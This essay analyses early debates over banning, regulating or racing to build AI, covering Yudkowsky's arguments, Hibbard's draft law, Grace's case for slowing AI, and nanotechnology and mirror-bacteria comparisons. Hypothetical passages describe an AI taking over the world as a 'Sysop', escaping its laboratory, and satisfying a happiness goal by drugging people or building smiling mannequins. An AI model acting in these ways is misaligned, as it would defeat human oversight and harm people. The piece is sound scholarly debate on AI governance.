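Wain-Hobson also welcomed a footnote that extends the prohibition to mirror organisms. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might leave it alone. It could then spread widely among people, animals and plants. The scientists asked other researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

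Nobody could make a mirror bacterium in 2024, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. No one has announced one since. The proposal is narrow in Kurzweil's sense, because chemists can go on making individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. But it resembles what Joy wanted in one important way, because at least one signatory, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped before anyone knew how to make one.

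This limit is more likely to hold than most. Few laboratories could attempt to make a mirror bacterium, and an inspector who found one would be unlikely to mistake it for part of an ordinary vaccine project. Scientists also lose little by abstaining, because people will need a defence against mirror bacteria only if somebody makes them. Epstein finds a principle in several earlier American policies, which he calls "No Blue Sky", that scientists should not construct a pathogen unless it could plausibly cause a pandemic even if they didn't. The 1918 virus had already caused one, so studying it might help against the next.

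These advantages also helped at Asilomar: few people can do the work, everyone can recognise the object, and little is lost by leaving it alone. The third may matter most, since its absence defeated Kurzweil and Joy over the 1918 genome even though the other two were present. The first may not last. If building cells from scratch becomes cheap, many more laboratories will be able to try, and a footnote about American federal funding will not bind those that use private money. As with the nanotechnologists' replicators, nobody has yet had to decide against making a mirror bacterium that they knew how to make.

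## The Singularity Institute's argument that AI could not be stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected artificial intelligence to become easier to build every year, until almost anyone could do it. By contrast, scientists can keep a promise not to make mirror bacteria partly because so few laboratories could try. In a mailing-list message of February 2001, Yudkowsky called the threats Joy described "more or less real" but dismissed Joy's remedies as unworkable. He gave his reasons four months later in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which set out the Singularity Institute's design for a benevolent AI at nearly book length. Its final chapter, on policy, rejected both relinquishment and regulation.

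### A ban that can never fail

Yudkowsky thought that what a ban has to achieve depends on the technology. People who want to ban cloning or genetically modified food can tolerate some cheating, because they are trying to keep the technology from becoming common enough to change society. But a ban on what he called a catalytic technology fails if anyone develops it even once. He put AI and nanotechnology in this category, and presumably chose the name because a small amount of a catalyst can set off a large reaction.

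Gene editing illustrates the difference. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children from embryos whose genes he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no clinic has since made the procedure routine. The ban has worked fairly well for an ordinary technology, but it would have failed with the first birth if edited embryos had been a catalytic one.

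Yudkowsky claimed that a ban on AI would have to be perfect, because a single AI could do irreversible damage. This depends on his forecast that a seed AI, one designed to improve itself, would do so very quickly once it was good enough at programming. If AI improves gradually instead, and people can still switch off the first dangerous system, even a ban that some people evade can do a lot of good.

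### From governments to a lone programmer

Joy had written that "we" must relinquish these technologies. Yudkowsky objected that the word implied "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". He argued that if humanity could decide against AI, it could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. At most, he expected the United States and most other countries to adopt an official policy against AI.

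The comparison with hunger is only partly apt. Feeding people takes money and effort, while complying with a ban mostly means refraining from something. But a campaign against hunger would be a great success if it fed 99 percent of the hungry, while a ban on a catalytic technology could still end in disaster if 99 percent of laboratories obeyed it.

Yudkowsky also thought that a ban on AI would become easier to defy over time. Chips were doubling in power every couple of years, a trend known as Moore's Law, and companies would keep improving them for other purposes even if governments banned AI. More computing power makes up for a programmer's limited insight into intelligence. The programmer can, for example, have a computer produce many variations on a program, keep the best ones and repeat the process, a method called directed evolution.

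He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above any human being, slowly falling. The best research projects were peaks below it, and the first AI would appear when the line reached the tallest peak. A ban might lower the peaks, but the line would keep falling. Countries that ignored the ban would be able to create AI first, then smaller factions, and then "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually, AI might arise by accident on a computer with a thousand times the power of a human brain or a network with a million times that power.

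This picture implies that a ban would delay AI, though Yudkowsky did not work out by how long. If the outlaws were less gifted than the researchers they replaced, and needed 1,000 times as much computing power to make up for it, they would have to wait for about ten doublings, which would take 20 years if power doubled every two years. If they could somehow use all the world's networked computers, and the total power of these doubled every nine months, the wait would be seven and a half years, which is still long enough to matter.

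No government has banned AI, so Yudkowsky's predicted sequence of events after a ban remains untested. A lone hacker building AI seemed more plausible when he thought that brilliant programming was the hard part. Since then, the companies with the most capable systems have needed enormous data centres to build them. An accidental AI looks even less likely, because the world's computing power has grown vastly since 2001 and no one has reported one. His general point about falling costs has held up better, since much smaller laboratories can often do what only the largest could do a few years earlier.

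A government could try to close this loophole by halting progress in computer chips as well. Yudkowsky asked anyone who claimed they could do that to abolish nuclear weapons first, "just as a test case". Nuclear weapons have few or no civilian uses, so giving them up should be much easier than giving up better computers.

Humanity has not passed this test, since nine countries have nuclear weapons. But it is a test of whether governments will give up something they already have and rely on for protection. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Governments have done better at not acquiring the weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, more than the nine that have them now.

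Nuclear weapons also protect their owners, which an AI indifferent to human life would not do. A government that understood this would have no reason to want such an AI. Yudkowsky would answer that people will build one by mistake, believing it is safe or will obey them. Persuading governments that they are mistaken may be hard, but it is a different task from persuading them to disarm.

### What a failed ban would do

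Yudkowsky thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban. Like Kurzweil, he expected it to drive the work underground and give the lead to less careful builders. Researchers could no longer spread safety theory through universities and companies. Computers would keep improving, so building an AI would require less understanding. Nanotechnology might also arrive before AI, which he considered the more dangerous order.

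He expected some of this harm even from a campaign that changed no laws. People who came to see AI as evil would think of it as an enemy to restrain, which he believed was the wrong way to design an AI. They would also fail to distinguish careful projects from careless ones. Campaigners could preserve that distinction by criticising careless projects a little more harshly, but he thought it was close to fantasy to expect that much knowledge and maturity from them.

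He also offered a psychological explanation for the appeal of relinquishment. He wrote that people who hear of a threat run from it when they would do better to make "a 10-degree course change", and that they feel a need to do something, even the wrong thing, to seem in control. This may be true of some campaigners, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and the same need could just as well attract someone to a plan for building the dangerous machine himself.

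However, a ban need not stop work on safety theory. During the pause before Asilomar, biologists stopped certain experiments but kept discussing how to make them safe. A government could likewise forbid large AI projects while paying for safety research. It is also unclear how much safety theory existed for a ban to disrupt. Two years later, Yudkowsky described his own theory as "confessedly incomplete".

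### Why he rejected regulation too

Yudkowsky also opposed government regulation of AI, mainly because he did not think the regulators would understand the problem. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right. He thought a committee would enforce whatever it found most plausible.

He had heard many proposals for compulsory safety features, all for something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" in the spirit of Asimov's Laws. He thought that once an AI had stopped wanting to be Friendly, it was already too late, and no such feature would contain it. He also thought a law requiring these features might force good designers to use a bad design.

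Yudkowsky thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that even then the board might do more harm by imposing its ideas on the others. This leaves out what inspectors usually do. Air safety inspectors don't have to be better engineers than aircraft designers, because they can make the designers show their work. They are also there to stop competent people from cutting corners when a competitor is close behind.

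His argument about verification is stronger. The Foresight Institute's rule that replicators should carry encrypted blueprints is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can look at the blueprint. An inspector could also check some features of his AI design, though with more difficulty. But the design also required that the programmers and the AI work towards the same ends, and that the programmers not deceive themselves when they explained their reasons to it, and an inspector can't verify either of these by examining the machine.

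Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendly AI to one requiring modular code, which is written in separate parts so that changing one doesn't break the rest. If programmers don't understand modularity, a law can only make them write code that looks modular. He did not believe any law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory and would use test problems and lists of design features to aid their judgement.

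Nobody has written such a law since. But few safety laws guarantee safety, and people still find building codes worthwhile. Yudkowsky needed a guarantee because he thought there would be no chance to recover from the first failure. His objection also applies much less to a ban than to regulation, because an inspector who can't tell whether a powerful AI is Friendly may still be able to tell whether anyone is building one.

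### Bill Hibbard's draft law

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought the Institute was wrong to put its trust in individual researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that researchers might have the ideas, but wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs, which would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of military and political power. He argued that only a strong public movement could make these AIs serve everyone else.

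Yudkowsky replied the next day that anyone with such "small and mean" goals would lack the understanding to build an AI that carried them out. He argued that the AI would do something its makers did not intend, and everyone would die. People who quarrelled about its values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He said that no guidelines he wrote could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them themselves.

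Hibbard was right about who would own the machines. Yudkowsky's reply relies on the hope that no selfish person would also be competent, which seems too convenient. But he does identify a danger that Hibbard neglected, which is that a democratic government could destroy the world by mistake as easily as a company could.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the pace of change, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested was the main point. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, leaving time for public debate and inspections. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would improve itself too fast for either. He conceded that if AI spread gradually and officials could understand the choices, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics".

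Hibbard agreed with the Singularity Institute about prohibition. He wrote that governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wished, leave it alone, or regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible, because outlaws would build AI anyway, and politically unlikely, because people would want its benefits. But he put the probability of an unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He did not explain how he arrived at that estimate.

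Hibbard had an answer to outlaw projects, which Yudkowsky's argument lacked. He argued that a secret project would have to hide its large computers, talented staff and network use, which would slow it down. The cooperating projects might have the backing of the American government, with its $2.3 trillion budget. He was less sure what to do about countries that refused to regulate. He hoped that dictatorships would continue to disappear and that democracies would learn to work together, but governments can't count on either today.

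Yudkowsky then gave Hibbard a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard did so three days later, after warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. His rule covered any machine that could learn and perform at least $10^{15}$ operations per second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and it would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

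To enforce the rule strictly, the government would run its own AI project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and forbid all others. Manufacturers would fit powerful chips with a device that shut them down if someone connected too many of them without a certificate. Only inspected computer centres could buy the fastest chips, and police would cultivate informers. In a milder version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced those inspectors that the design complied. Treaties would extend the system abroad, and it would have to last only until a safe AI took over enforcement.

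In his next message, Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky's objection to the happiness rule. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with this goal could satisfy it by drugging everyone, or by filling the world with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" whose faces looked happy. The AI would appear safe until it became powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn that people's happiness comes from family, freedom and worthwhile work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

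Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A machine can understand what makes people happy and still pursue whatever its makers taught it to count as happiness. Hibbard's rule, if Congress had adopted it, would have required every large project to use a design that might kill everyone, which is what Yudkowsky had predicted regulators would do.

The proposal's other half, enforcement, does not depend on the happiness rule. A government could use licences and inspectors to stop large projects without knowing how to build a safe one. But Yudkowsky was right that Moore's Law would make any fixed limit on computing speed obsolete, so the government would have had to keep changing it. Hibbard chose $10^{15}$ operations per second as a rough boundary for machines much more intelligent than people. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the H100, a single chip that performs about that many AI training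 operations per second. Hibbard also thought $10^{12}$ operations per second per chip would be plenty for home use, and ordinary smartphones now exceed that.

His own institute has since taken up the challenge he set Hibbard. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sketches an international agreement, written partly because members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals.

### Contempt for democracy?

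Hibbard came to think the Institute's real objection was to democracy. On his website, he accused the Institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public", and said the debate reminded him of arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always cause misery when they get power.

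Yudkowsky wrote in May 2003 that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that "it does not confer infallibility". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

Yudkowsky was right that a vote can't settle whether a design will work. But whether anyone should take the risk of building the machine is not a technical question, and people might reasonably want a vote on it. A small group that says the public doesn't understand the danger has a reason to inform the public, but Yudkowsky treated public ignorance as a reason to keep the government out.

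Hibbard returned to the subject three years later, before the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard 2006), he complained that the organisers had invited no one to speak in favour of regulation. In *A question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard 2006), submitted the same day, he asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he wanted to know how anyone but a government could enforce a Friendly design.

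In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI would probably become what he called a Sysop, an operating system for the whole solar system that would stop people from harming one another or building a hostile AI. He added that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to do this, based on what would be best. He therefore believed that a Friendly AI could permanently enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, though he didn't believe human beings could.

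### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky later put the argument in a more general form, in a chapter that he drafted in 2006 for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) classified plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A **local** strategy needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.
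- A **majoritarian** strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters, to go along.
- A **unanimous** strategy fails if even a few people refuse.

Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, he wrote, while slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. He thought worldwide political change was possible but vastly harder than raising $100 million, and that building a political movement would probably take decades and require luck.

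The strategies that can work against unfriendly AI depend on what AI turns out to be like. If no single AI can cause a catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly ones can protect people from the rest, it is enough for most developers to be careful. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence would determine the outcome. If that AI was Friendly, it could prevent a hostile one from existing. A single group might then save the world, but it would have to solve an extremely hard technical problem on the first attempt.

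In the worst case he described, one AI could destroy humanity despite all the Friendly ones, and nothing could stop people from building more AIs. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where sooner or later you deal the ace of clubs.

This way of sorting strategies explains why a small nonprofit would rather write software than lobby governments, but governments can pass laws and sign treaties, so it gives them no such reason. Yudkowsky also made halting a technology look harder than it has to be. A halt doesn't need everyone's consent if the people who refuse can't get what they need to build the technology. Terrorists have never agreed to do without nuclear weapons, but they can't get the uranium or plutonium. If building an AI also requires something scarce, such as large numbers of advanced chips, a majority that controls the supply can stop the minority.

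### Technologies that people slowed or did without

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thought history was evidence against the claim that nobody can stop a useful technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) listed valuable technologies that she guessed were progressing far more slowly than they could because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. American regulators, for instance, forbade human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

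Grace also thought the pressure to develop a useful technology was weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. The delay shows that a technology can go undeveloped for years even when many people need it, though no one was trying to hold penicillin back.

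Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, came to a similar conclusion in his 2022 essay *Paths Untaken*. He found many technologies that people had delayed or given up, including some that had looked strategically valuable and almost inevitable. He thought people probably underestimate how often this happens, because a technology that nobody deployed is hard to study. That is plausible, but the same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether people held back or just weren't interested. Grace admitted that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons might belong on her list only if they were useful.

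Most of these cases also involve ordinary technologies in Yudkowsky's sense. France banned fracking in 2011, while American companies went on to produce record amounts of gas with it. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China kept building new ones. Countries can often keep out a technology they dislike, but that would not be enough for a catalytic technology.

Solar geoengineering is a closer comparison, because one country could probably do it alone. Aircraft would spray reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth, at a cost that many governments could afford. No government has tried it on a scale that would affect the climate. Harvard researchers abandoned even a small balloon experiment after years of opposition. Yet in 2022 the founder of an American start-up launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking anyone's permission.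 He did no harm because he released far too little to change the weather, but a single illegal AI project might be harmful.

In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had adopted them widely. A Chinese company had already offered one for sale. Here too the ban kept the weapons rare but came too late to prevent their development.

The history of encryption supports Yudkowsky more directly, since encryption, like AI, is largely mathematics and software. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to control research by denying funding to some projects and classifying the results of others. It gave up in the 1980s, once researchers in other countries were doing the same work. American export rules lasted longer and kept strong encryption out of Microsoft Windows for more than ten years, but foreign companies sold it instead. The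 American controls delayed the spread of encryption but did not stop it.

Physicists had a similar experience with nuclear fission. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and that one refusal defeated the plan, as Yudkowsky would have expected. One of the group's papers prompted two German scientists to alert their war ministry. In 1940 American physicists tried again and did withhold their results. German scientists never learned from them that purified graphite would work in a reactor, and they spent the war trying to obtain heavy water. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

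The physicists had no world government to make them keep quiet. Grace argued that people often coordinate without one. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because hardly anyone sees a reason to. If AI researchers believed that a particular kind of machine would probably kill them, most would decline to build it for a similar reason. Her comparison partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "we", but it doesn't apply to researchers who disagree about the danger, and so far many do.

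More recent law has mostly avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is preventing dangerous AI from being developed. In February 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to prohibit certain uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. A company can still develop such a system in its own laboratory, and it risks a fine only when it puts the system on the market or into use. In 2001 Yudkowsky had distinguished between giving up the use of a technology and giving up its invention, and he thought that giving up its use was "at least vaguely plausible". Rules about sale and use come too late if an AI can escape from the laboratory that made it.

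### A delay is not a permanent ban

None of these cases shows that people could permanently prevent the invention of a useful, catalytic technology, but several show that people can delay one for years. Yudkowsky recognised this difference in 2001, when he wrote that relinquishing a technology makes sense only if a delay of a few years is worth letting a noncompliant state or faction develop it first. He clearly thought it was not, but he never estimated how long the delay would last or what people might do with the extra time.

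His image of the card deck has the same gap. In a shuffled deck of 52 cards, the ace of clubs turns up after about 26 cards on average. That takes less than half a minute at one card a second, but about 26 years at one card a year. A ban that makes dangerous projects half as frequent doubles the wait, even if some project is certain to succeed eventually.

Grace thought that people who worried about AI often mistakenly treated any delay as worthless if they could not stop AI forever, and any regulation as worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She added that this criticism might be unfair. She also objected that they were willing to attempt the enormously difficult task of designing a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one, yet dismissed political coordination because it was difficult.

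Yudkowsky argued that faster computers make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely, so a ban that left computers improving would gradually increase the danger. But he also expected to improve his theory of Friendliness "with time and experience". The value of a delay therefore depends on whether safety researchers learn faster than people who defy the ban gain from cheaper computing. It also depends on whether the ban slows careful developers more than careless ones, which was his main fear.

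Yudkowsky later put some value on even a short delay. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript posted in 2021, he advised people to work with whichever leading developer would prefer to coordinate and not destroy the world. He said that even if others built the same technology and ended the world a year later, that would be better than the world ending immediately. In 2001 he had been more hopeful, and wanted to use the available time to finish a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

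## The Singularity Institute's case for building Friendly AI first

Yudkowsky's claim that people could not stop AI did not show that anyone should build it, so he needed further reasons. The most urgent was a fear of nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnological weapons would probably destroy humanity unless a superhuman AI arrived in time to prevent it. He held this view before Joy's essay appeared, and more than a year before he published a design for a benevolent AI.

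### The race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that people would win by creating an AI, but that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology". He estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's forecast of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and moved it earlier to allow for recent progress. He put the chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at 95 percent, with even odds by 2012, then changed the latter date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and the uploading of human minds to computers in 2040.

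On these dates AI would come about ten years too late, so he set a deadline of 2010. He thought he could meet it because AI was relatively easy to speed up with money. He dismissed uploading because it was 30 years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up.

*The Plan* gives no estimate of humanity's chances. Its 30 percent probability of "nanowar" is a made-up figure used to explain how to compare choices. Yudkowsky's real estimate was much worse. In March 1999 he told the Extropians' mailing list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", according to a reply by den Otter, another contributor. He thought a nanotechnological war would most likely come before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003. Den Otter concluded instead from these numbers that people needed a spacecraft to escape.

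In 1999, Yudkowsky changed his mind about what disaster to expect. In a January message, he predicted that researchers at Foresight or Zyvex would naively publish their methods and someone would "reduce the Earth to grey goo". Another contributor, Billy Brown, objected that Foresight's people had thought hard about how to avoid this. An August message, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, is almost certainly also by Yudkowsky. In it, he was less worried about goo than about "deliberately developed weapons", because he thought people always use technologies with military potential.

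The word "always" is too strong, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and the United States destroyed its biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected powerful organisations to develop such weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack. But his support for saying that humanity would probably die was weak, because he admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos" and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long its software would take to write.

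More than a decade after 2015, nobody has built an assembler. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, lists among Yudkowsky's mistakes the forecast of near-term extinction from nanotechnology and his expectation that his own team could develop a general AI before 2010. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped or better defended his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. The two failed forecasts matter here because the plan's urgency came from their dates.

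Yudkowsky's urgency also came before his concern with benevolence. He wrote in *The Plan* that he didn't think people could "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity they got, because the alternative was destruction. Some of his correspondents thought he had this the wrong way round. In a 1999 exchange on the Extropians' list, one contributor preferred to wait for uploading. The writer who replied, probably Yudkowsky since the dates were his, said this would mean preventing nanotechnological war for 45 years, from 2015 until ordinary people could upload themselves in 2060. The writer might believe that was possible once someone had ended all war and all drug use. His opponent answered that the Singularity was more destructive than such a war, and that causing one to prevent the other was like "using a nuke against a riot".

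### Which technology should come first?

Joy's essay gave people who wanted to speed up the Singularity a proposal to argue against. In June 2000 Brian Atkins, who helped to found the Singularity Institute the next month, asked on the mailing list whether speeding it up might offer "another path for us instead of relinquishment". Hal Finney, who quoted him, complained that Joy had lumped together three technologies with different dangers. He thought the main danger was misuse for nanotechnology, accidents for biotechnology, and, for AI, the difficulty of living in a world where people might no longer be the most intelligent beings. Separating the dangers in this way lets people ask which one to face first.

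A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered that AI should come first. He argued that developing AI safely would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than developing nanotechnology safely would reduce the risk from AI. His main reason was that AI is the only one of these technologies that can have a conscience. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology could work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to design weapons, but a molecular factory can't refuse to make them. Owning a molecular factory also wouldn't help anyone give an AI the right goals.

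Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose that AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, that nanotechnology has a 50 percent chance, and that a Friendly AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 percent. If AI comes first, humanity has a 76 percent chance of surviving both ($0.80 \times 0.95$). If nanotechnology comes first and does nothing to make AI safer, the chance is 40 percent ($0.50 \times 0.80$).

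This result holds even if AI is very dangerous. If AI had a 90 percent chance of destroying humanity, people would have a 9.5 percent chance of surviving if AI came first and a 5 percent chance if nanotechnology came first. Both chances are terrible, but the chance is nearly twice as high with AI first, because people have to face the 90 percent risk either way. Yudkowsky believed AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he correctly called this "logically beside the point".

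The danger of AI matters if people can give up AI. In the example with a 90 percent risk, a world with only nanotechnology would have a 50 percent chance of surviving, far better than the 9.5 percent chance if AI is built first. The ordering argument therefore needs the premise that nobody can stop AI. Under that premise, the danger of AI is no longer a reason against building it, and people can choose only when to build it and who should do so.

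The calculation also assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose instead that the risk from nanotechnology is only 1 percent, and that waiting for it lets people halve the risk from AI, from 20 percent to 10. Waiting then gives an 89 percent chance of survival, while building AI first gives only 80 percent, even if the Friendly AI removes nearly all of the danger from nanotechnology.

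If waiting halves the risk from AI, and a Friendly AI cuts the risk from nanotechnology tenfold, waiting is safer whenever the nanotechnology risk is below about 12 percent. Yudkowsky thought it was far higher, so for him the argument favoured haste. But he had written in *The Plan* that he never did this kind of arithmetic, because getting the relative sizes right "to within an order of magnitude" was enough for clear advice. Here a tenfold error would change the advice, because people would do better to wait if the risk was 5 percent instead of 50.

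### Why he thought waiting would not help

Yudkowsky denied that waiting would make AI safer. He argued that faster computers would make AI easier to build but would not obviously help to make it Friendly, because Friendliness depended on the design and on how well the programmers understood it. He concluded that building AI would become easier every year relative to making it Friendly.

In 2001 he thought the situation was still favourable. A single chip performed about a billion operations per second, too slow for anyone but a genius to build an AI with it. He wrote that anyone who could make one run on a Pentium III, then an ordinary home computer chip, was "vastly smarter than I am" and would, he hoped, know far more about Friendliness too. Later, merely good programmers would be able to build an AI, and many of them would not be good enough to make it safe. He therefore thought it best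 to create a Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough to run one.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that building an AI takes a score of 160 on some scale of ability, and making it Friendly takes 130. If faster computers lower the score for building by three points a year, the two scores are equal after ten years. After that, some of the people who can build an AI can't make it Friendly. But if research also lowers the score for Friendliness by three points a year, the gap stays at 30 points, and everyone who can build an AI can also make it Friendly.

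Yudkowsky's text gives some reason to expect such progress. He listed the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness separately from the intelligence needed to apply one, and using a theory usually takes less talent than discovering it. He was right that "delaying FAI [Friendly AI] research will not make it any easier to develop Friendliness", but people could continue the research while delaying the AI itself.

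He also thought Friendliness would be harder to achieve if developers used enormous computing power to create AI by directed evolution instead of designing it, and that a project that skipped Friendliness would then finish ahead of the others. Humanity might survive ten leading projects under these conditions, he wrote, but not a hundred. This part of his argument about computing power has held up better, since companies now produce their AI systems by training enormous networks on data, which is much closer to directed evolution than to the careful design he envisioned.

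However, he had not always treated extra computing power as a danger. In case nanotechnology came first, *The Plan* recommended designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance. It would run on the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology made possible, and its speed would compensate for its limited intelligence. He called this the single most effective way to prepare, though by the reasoning of 2001 it was also one of the most dangerous ways to build an AI.

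The race also affected Yudkowsky's own safety measures. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a "controlled ascent", in which a self-improving AI slows down so that its programmers can keep up. In one example, the AI stops seeking further growth after 50,000 unchecked improvements and calls the programmers. If it somehow reaches 51,000, it suspends its activity until they arrive. But Yudkowsky also wanted the ascent to be fast enough that a careless project could not overtake. A smaller lead over other projects would leave the programmers less time for checking, so trying to finish ahead of careless projects gave them a reason to be less careful themselves.

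He did not expect the burden to be large in other ways. He thought even a rushed project would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a careless rival would save very little time by leaving Friendliness out. This prediction came from his own theory, which no one had tested on an AI of the kind he meant. If Friendliness instead took half the work, the careless project would have a large advantage.

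### The arithmetic of a necessary risk

Yudkowsky thought that supporters of relinquishment were bad at comparing risks. In June 2001 he described a choice between accepting a 20 percent existential risk and trying a method that had a 5 percent chance of avoiding all existential risk. If the method failed, humanity would face a 90 percent risk. He feared that people who found every existential risk equally unacceptable would choose the method because it offered some hope of complete safety.

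That would be a bad choice, because a 95 percent chance of a 90 percent risk is an overall risk of 85.5 percent, more than four times the 20 percent they were trying to avoid. The mistake he describes is real, since someone who considers only whether a danger exists may ignore how likely it is.

His example shows that relinquishment is the worse choice if it almost never works, but not how likely it is to work. If a successful ban removes the risk, a failed one leaves a risk of $r$, and Friendly AI has a risk of $f$, then relinquishment is safer when its chance of success is greater than $1 - f/r$. With his figures of 20 percent for $f$ and 90 percent for $r$, the ban would need about a 78 percent chance of success. If $f$ were 60 percent, it would need only about a 33 percent chance.

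He gave no evidence for the three figures and presumably did not mean them as estimates. The low figure for Friendly AI is the hardest to accept, because its makers would have only one attempt.

His comparison also assumes the Institute could guarantee that humanity faced only the 20 percent risk. But the Institute could only try to build a Friendly AI, and someone else might build an unfriendly one first. Suppose it had a 10 percent chance of winning the race, and humanity faced his 90 percent risk if it lost. The overall risk would then be $0.10 \times 20 + 0.90 \times 90 = 83$ percent, hardly better than the ban's 85.5 percent. Yudkowsky hoped to improve these odds by persuading other projects to adopt his ideas. But if he could count the people he might persuade, supporters of a ban could do the same.

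His example also leaves out a ban that holds for some years and then fails.

### "Hold the horses until we're ready"

Yudkowsky had used a similar example on the Extropians' list in April 2001, in a dispute with Eugene Leitl. Leitl expected AIs to become powerful very quickly and to have purposes of their own, because they would be subject to evolution. He said he did not need to be certain of this, because a non-negligible chance of catastrophe was enough to make the attempt "a monumentally bad idea". He asked whether people like Yudkowsky let their children play soccer on a minefield. He thought Joy was right but cared little for the word relinquishment. He wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready".

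Yudkowsky replied that it was "emotionally understandable" for Leitl to have "an allergy to planetary risks". He argued that people who could not tolerate existential risk would reject a 20 percent risk in favor of a 1 percent chance of complete safety and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk. This would be a mistake, because the overall risk of the option they prefer is 59.4 percent. He called this preference the basic emotional motive behind Joy's theory of relinquishment.

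But Leitl had not made that mistake, because he had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban that would fail 99 times in 100. Joy had not said that he would accept a 1 percent chance of success either. He proposed relinquishment because he thought it might work. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely governments and laboratories were to stop, but Yudkowsky wrote as if they disagreed because Joy could not face danger.

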